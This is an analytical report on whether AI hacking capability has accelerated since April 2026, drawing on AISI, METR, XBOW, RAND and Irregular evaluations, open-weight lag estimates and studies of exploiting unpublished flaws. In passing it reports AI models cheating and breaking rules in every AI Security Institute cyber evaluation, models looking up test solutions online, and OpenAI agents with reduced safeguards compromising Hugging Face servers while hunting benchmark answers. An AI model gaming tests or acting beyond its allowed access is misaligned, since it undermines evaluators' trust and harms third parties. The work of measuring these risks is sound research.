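Tests by XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, suggest a similar excess. In a chart described by The Decoder, Mythos Preview found about 11 weaknesses for every one it missed and GPT-5.5 about 7.5, while models from the preceding months found between two and five. Again using a *β* of 0.6, that puts Mythos Preview about 1.3 doublings above the best earlier model and GPT-5.5 about 0.7. XBOW's tasks have no human times, so these conversions are only rough estimates.

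These results support an excess of roughly one doubling, and the long tasks suggest two or more. The size of the excess is uncertain because the suite can no longer set an upper limit on the longest horizons, but measurement error probably doesn't explain all of it.

The excess in April seems to have been smaller in software work than in hacking. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's data, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 months to 4. If the trend line were fitted to eight evenly spaced models, a shift that small would put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon only about 30% above the earlier trend.

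### A jump or a new rate?

A fitted doubling time can fall sharply even when the pace has not changed. Suppose five models are released four months apart and their horizons double every eight months, rising from four minutes to 16 minutes over 16 months. If the last model's horizon were instead 64 minutes, two doublings higher, the best-fit line through all five would have a doubling time of 4.4 months, although the horizons of the first four would still double every eight months.

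The table continues the example in two ways to show how quickly data from later models would correct the mistake. In one, the horizon keeps its gain but goes back to doubling every eight months. In the other, it doubles every four months from then on. Each fitted doubling time uses all the models released up to that month.

| Month | Horizon after a jump | Fitted doubling time | Horizon at a new rate | Fitted doubling time |
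|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 min | 4.4 months | 64 min | 4.4 months |
| 20 | 91 min | 4.2 months | 128 min | 3.9 months |
| 24 | 128 min | 4.3 months | 256 min | 3.7 months |
| 28 | 181 min | 4.5 months | 512 min | 3.7 months |

After the jump, the fitted doubling time initially gets even shorter. A year later it is still 4.5 months, although the horizon has been doubling every eight months throughout that year. A single line fitted to the whole period has to rise from the early models' short horizons to the later models' long ones, so its growth rate includes the jump.

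Fitting a separate line to the models from the jump onwards would distinguish the two cases, giving a doubling time of eight months in one and four in the other. The two horizons would differ by a factor of 1.4 after four months, two after eight months and 2.8 after a year. If each horizon could be wrong by a factor of two, evaluators would need eight to 12 months of new models to tell the cases apart. Counting from April 2026, they could do so in December 2026 at the earliest, and only if they had tasks long enough to measure the new models.

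AISI's mid-2026 estimate of 67 to 91 days per doubling therefore doesn't settle whether the pace is accelerating, because either a jump or a new rate could have produced that estimate.

#### What happened after April

GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks, which suggests that Mythos Preview was not a lone outlier. But the match could reflect either a one-time jump or a faster rate of progress, since developers often adopt similar methods at about the same time. A jump and a faster trend can also occur together, as Epoch's findings on reasoning models show.

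GPT-6 Astra's large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol, on Irregular's tests and on Zero Energy, are evidence against a long pause after April, but some of those gains may have been OpenAI catching up with other developers. Irregular says GPT-6 Astra solved one scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved, which leaves open whether another developer's model had already solved it.

Vulnerability disclosures outside the test suites also rose suddenly. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 high- or critical-severity software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos Preview. Some of the rise presumably came from more people searching, since The Decoder reports that Anthropic had given roughly 50 companies access to the model. The figure supports a real gain in capability in April or soon after, but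 a single high month is as consistent with a one-time jump as with a faster rate of improvement.

### Is general ability accelerating too?

Epoch AI's index gives little sign that AI progress as a whole sped up in April 2026. Epoch AI describes the index's growth since September 2024 as linear, which on this scale means a constant pace. A general speedup would have made a new rate in hacking easier to believe.

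In its table of scores, a straight line through the record-setting reasoning models up to March 2026 reaches 159.4 points on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, a more powerful version of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, about two months ahead of the line, though the line is within the score's 90% interval. Ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, slightly below the line. Claude Fable 5, which set the next record in June, was a little over one month ahead. In hacking, AISI's trend doubles every 4.7 months, so GPT-5.5 would be that far ahead if its time horizon were twice the trend's value.

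Mythos Preview is not among the record-setting models in that table, but others have placed it on the index. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to alarm over the model's time horizon on METR's software tasks. He cited a graph by the writer Ramez Naam to argue that Mythos Preview was "not actually far off trend" on Epoch's broader measure.

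Marcus's point is good evidence against a general acceleration in April, but weaker evidence against an acceleration in hacking. An average over many subjects can stay on trend while one of them improves faster. He also thinks the model's methods probably work best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where software can check answers formally. Hacking tasks share some of that advantage, so his explanation is consistent with unusually fast progress in hacking.

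Marcus's other objections apply only partly to AISI's results. He considers 50% success a low bar and says that METR's tasks would still be hard enough to measure models at 80%. AISI already uses 80%, and even its longest tasks don't challenge the best models. Marcus also compares extrapolating AI trends to expecting a baby that doubled its weight in four months to keep doubling until college. This is a sound warning about forecasts, but it doesn't address whether growth has already sped up.

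*The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, takes a similar view to Marcus. It discusses Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 under the heading "Frontier AI Capabilities Remain on Trend", citing Mythos Preview's success on every Cybench task and GPT-5.5's completion of an AISI range. Neither result shows whether the models were on trend, because completing a test doesn't measure the rate of progress, and Cybench has now reached its ceiling too.

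According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, AISI suggested in April that offensive cyber skill may be emerging as a by-product of better autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, steady general improvement could produce a burst of progress in hacking once models became reliable enough to finish long chains of steps, after which hacking would return to the general pace. This explanation favours a one-time jump over lasting acceleration, but it is a hypothesis, and developers could also speed up progress in hacking by training for it directly.

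General progress may be speeding up again. Globaia reports that METR, in an assessment dated 5 November 2026, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR said the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Its estimate from test scores includes models that Anthropic had not released, so public trends would not yet show their effect. If METR is right, the doubling time for hacking could shorten in 2027 even if April 2026 was only a jump.

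### Why AISI changed its verdict

In May 2026, AISI said it was "unclear" whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 marked a new trend, and that its evidence did not show how the pace would develop. In a later comparison of open-weight and closed models, AISI described the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as "some of the largest jumps" in cyber capability since it began testing. That phrase describes the size of the change without claiming a new rate of progress.

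By December, AISI was using stronger language. In its post on Zero Energy, it described a "rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026" and, as quoted by The Straits Times, said that on current evidence it did not expect "this acceleration" to slow down.

The statement included no new doubling time, but AISI had since seen two more strong models solve its hardest range. An isolated break is now less plausible than it was in May, because newer models have clearly not fallen back to the level of early 2026. But later models would also stay at the higher level after a one-time jump, so this doesn't establish an acceleration. The lack of evidence for a slowdown is also weak support for an acceleration, because a slowdown would be hard to detect with a suite at its ceiling and a range that models either solve or fail.

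AISI's failed forecasts are stronger evidence, because progress repeatedly exceeded them even as the institute raised them. After a single jump, one correction should be enough, and new results would then fall on both sides of the forecast. If the growth rate itself has risen, forecasts that assume the old rate will keep falling short, which looks more like what happened to AISI.

AISI's forecasts could have repeatedly fallen short for other reasons. AISI may have raised them too little after April or overestimated the difficulty of its new ranges, or models may have made several separate jumps. AISI has not published the series of forecasts, so outsiders can't tell how large the errors were or whether they grew. According to cursdeguvernare.ro, AISI itself called the results evidence of substantial progress but said readers should interpret them with nuance.

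AISI's claim of "acceleration" is therefore best read as a judgement that progress has been unusually fast since April. The evidence that the doubling time has been shorter since late 2024 is considerably stronger than the evidence that it shortened further in 2026.

Longer tasks could show whether the doubling time shortened further. AISI would need to run Mythos Preview and the newest models on the same set of longer tasks, with the same token limit, and compare their horizons. If horizons kept doubling every 4.7 months after the jump, a model seven months newer than Mythos Preview should have a horizon about three times as long. If they doubled every 2.6 months, the middle of AISI's mid-2026 range, it should be six to seven times as long.

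## What a horizon does not say about real attacks

When the cyber horizon doubles, the danger from AI hacking does not necessarily double too. Expecting it to double assumes that a longer horizon brings proportionally more successful attacks, that the test tasks resemble real attacks, that defenders stay passive, and that attackers can use the models that evaluators test.

Even within the tests, a model with twice the horizon of an older one does not succeed twice as often. With a steepness *β* of 0.6, its odds of solving any given task are 1.8 times as high. A success rate of 1% becomes 1.8%, 50% becomes 65%, and 95% becomes 97%. The gain in percentage points is largest for tasks the older model solved about half the time, and tiny for those it almost never or almost always solved.

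### Known goals and separate tasks

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports 96 tasks in the full narrow suite, 70 of which AISI uses for comparisons over time. Only eight of the 70 are at expert level, meaning they require ten or more years of experience. Another 18 usually require only a technical background. In every task, the model receives a target with a weakness and a description of what counts as success.

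A real attacker has to choose a target, get into its network, work out what is worth taking and avoid being caught. Even AISI's cyber ranges start after the attacker has got in.

Some of the tested skills carry over to live systems. In another exercise from July 2026, AISI engineers used several frontier models to look for faults in the institute's own research platform. For under £150 in tokens, one model found a chain of five steps that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data. Nobody had planted this route, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. But the model was being used by the platform's owners, so it didn't have to avoid detection. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, also cites a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed most human professionals at certain kinds of security testing on live company networks.

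### Tasks with published solutions

Models may do better on public CTF tasks than on real targets because they have seen the solutions. Peters found models looking up solutions online, and cites analyses in which prior exposure raised scores by up to about 14 percentage points on some tasks and made no difference on others.

Suppose exposure raises a model's success rate on tasks of a certain length from 36% to 50%. That length becomes its measured 50% horizon, but with a *β* of 0.6, its horizon without exposure would be about half as long.

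If exposure to the solutions doubled every model's horizon, the doubling time would stay the same. But newer models train on more recent text, so they have probably seen more of the solutions. Any resulting error matters more in short trends. Removing one doubling caused by exposure would lengthen the doubling time in Peters' long trend from 5 months to 5.4. In AISI's February trend, which covers about 14 months, it would lengthen the doubling time from 4.7 months to seven, though the actual effect of exposure on AISI's tasks may be far smaller.

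Models can also cheat to get answers during a test, and AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one set of tests took shortcuts or broke the rules.

Researchers can rule out published solutions by testing models on flaws that nobody has made public. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) did this in five software environments. Four contained flaws they had investigated, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched. They built the fifth by varying a protocol.

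Seven combinations of model and scaffold had up to three hours per task. The model had to exploit the flaw in attack tasks, and fix it without breaking the software in repair tasks. Grading programs scored each result from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

| Model | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.53 | 0.00 |
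| Kimi K3 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The average attack score across the five environments was about 0.36. For comparison, the researchers tested three other models on 209 publicly known flaws. GPT-5.5 exploited 96% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 80% and GPT-5.3 Codex 77%.

Heldt and colleagues warn that their data can't separate the effect of exposure, which looks large, from other causes of the gap. The two sets of results come from different models and scoring rules, and the unpublished flaws may be harder. The researchers also chose software they knew well, so the five environments are not a random sample.

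The scores vary widely even though none of these flaws had a public solution. Kimi K3 scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. The models used different scaffolds, and there are so few flaws that one or two that suit a particular model can change the ranking. Refusals probably don't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, because the score was no higher with access through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work.

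Opus 5's score of 0.60 shows that a model can exploit flaws without a published solution to copy. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy is further evidence, since they had no internet access and the range had no known route to the goal. Exposure to published solutions may inflate some horizons, but it can't explain all of the models' ability.

A cleaner test would give the same models flaws of similar difficulty, half public and half unpublished, and score them all the same way.

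### Attacks that nobody tries to stop

No one responds to intrusions in The Last Ones or Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the Zero Energy results provide no evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team".

Models may also improve faster at attacking unmonitored networks than monitored ones. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on most kinds of attack but almost the same on avoiding detection. A horizon measured without defenders could therefore double several times while the danger to a well-monitored company grows much less.

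Speed also matters in a real attack because defenders may notice and stop a slow one before it finishes, but a horizon doesn't measure the AI's speed. Suppose that a security team has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping an attack in each hour. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, and an attack that long would have an 11% chance of finishing. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, the chance would be 45%. A test that counts only successes would rate the two models equally. The 5% is invented, and a faster attack might be easier to notice.

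Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a month of this work across nine government organisations, at a cost of £13,000 in tokens. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, two pilot schemes have helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems.

Defenders must repair flaws as well as find them. In Heldt and colleagues' study, the models' attack scores were higher than their repair scores in three of the five unpublished environments and lower in the other two. In a separate experiment, agents took turns attacking and defending the same software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. That count exaggerates the attacker's strength, because the attacker also won if the defender's repair broke the program. The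 rounds also built on one another, so they are not independent trials.

AISI said in May that it planned to add active defences to its ranges. RAND also recommends tests with active defenders, but expects these tests to be much more complex and expensive, with results that depend on the defenders' skill.

### What novices can do with a model

A time horizon measures what a model does alone, not *uplift*, which is the difference between what people achieve with AI and without it. AISI commissioned RAND to measure uplift among people less skilled than expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The participants, some novices and others with technical training, attempted three complete attack chains in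 test systems. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. The differences in speed were not statistically significant, nor were most of the differences in completion.

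The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If half of the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, and chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 22 points between groups of that size. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues take as a sign that it gave them basic skills or the motivation to continue. Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups.

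In a follow-up, RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck. Not every result was an independent success, because in one case a model saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the same target.

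RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is a reasonable inference, but the follow-up did not test any novices. The agent did nearly all of the work, so the follow-up is closer to a horizon test than to an uplift trial.

The two studies show that a horizon only loosely tracks what people can do with AI. Opus 4.6 was released about six months after GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. At AISI's February rate of 4.7 months per doubling, the horizon would have grown 2.4-fold in that time. Yet the harder challenges went from almost impossible for people with a chatbot to routine for an agent. Some of that change came from the switch to an agent, which didn't need a novice to carry out its advice.

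If a model can do only part of an attack, a novice may get stuck on the rest, so a longer horizon may help very little until the model can do the whole attack. The novice's lack of skill then hardly matters. The danger from unskilled attackers could therefore stay low through several doublings of the horizon and then rise sharply with the next.

### Safeguards and the open-weight lag

Evaluators often switch off a closed model's safeguards, as AISI did for Zero Energy. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, also tested its American comparison models with safeguards off. A criminal with an ordinary account would face those safeguards, and the developer could monitor or ban the account.

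These controls make misuse harder but don't prevent it. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* notes that most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models. Before these results, the NCSC predicted that most threat groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

Once anyone can download a model's weights, its developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. The *open-weight lag* is the number of months by which such models trail the best closed ones, so it is roughly how long defenders have to prepare. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

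The lower figure comes from the narrow suite, where GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The higher one comes from The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the narrow suite better evidence because it has many more tasks. Lyptus Research's estimate was 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how much the lag depends on the measure. UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, just over three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But on average it reached step 17, about as far as Opus 4.6, which is five months older. On a test of exploiting flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious outcome in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

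Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 could solve scenarios in CyScenarioBench, something closed models first did in early 2026. Irregular suggests the gap between open and closed models may be shrinking on some long tasks.

A lag in months can be converted into a gap in horizons. If open models trail by *L* months and horizons double every *D* months, then:

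*H*(open) = *H*(closed) · 2^(−*L*/*D*)

When open models lag closed ones by five months and horizons double every five months, the open models' horizon is half as long. Lyptus' figures give the same ratio, because its lag and its recent doubling time are both 5.7 months. If the best closed models have a horizon of 3.2 hours, the best open ones should have about 1.6 hours. The table shows the open models' horizon as a share of the closed models' for each of AISI's three doubling times, using the middle of its mid-2026 range.

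| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 2.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 71% | 55% | 34% |
| 7 months | 55% | 36% | 15% |
| 10 months | 42% | 23% | 7% |

Open models can trail the frontier by fewer months and still fall further behind in ability. In 2025, they lagged by eight months while horizons doubled every eight months, so their horizon was half the frontier's. A lag of 5.5 months, the middle of AISI's newer range, puts them at 44% of the frontier's horizon if horizons double every 4.7 months and at 23% if they double every 2.6 months. The shorter lag would still give defenders less time to prepare.

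According to Help Net Security, Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to the Astra models during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so that lag would end between January and March 2027. Allowing for the whole year is sensible, because AISI warns that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

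Open models may also let attackers try more often. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, has similar ability to Opus 4.5 on the narrow suite. On tasks that both solved every time, AISI puts the cost per task at $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 for Opus 4.5. The same money would buy about 45 times as many attempts with the open model, although actual prices vary by provider. A horizon measures success per attempt, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

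### Why the tests may also understate the danger

Attackers don't have to accept an evaluator's token limit or simple scaffold, and raising the token limit alone can make a recent model's horizon several times longer. They can also help a model when it gets stuck. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A skilled person might get it past that point and let it continue. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy.

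An attacker who doesn't care which company to hit can try many. If a model had a 2% chance of breaking into a typical network, an attacker who used it on 100 unrelated networks would have an 87% chance of getting into at least one. Tests on a single network don't measure this advantage.

Heldt and colleagues report that in July 2026, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards compromised servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to a benchmark. The lack of active defenders in AISI's tests therefore doesn't mean that real organisations are safe.

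The errors in the two directions won't necessarily cancel out, because their size depends on the target. A bank with a capable security team is probably safer than the results on an unwatched range suggest. A small company with outdated software and no one monitoring its network may be easier to attack than Zero Energy. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.
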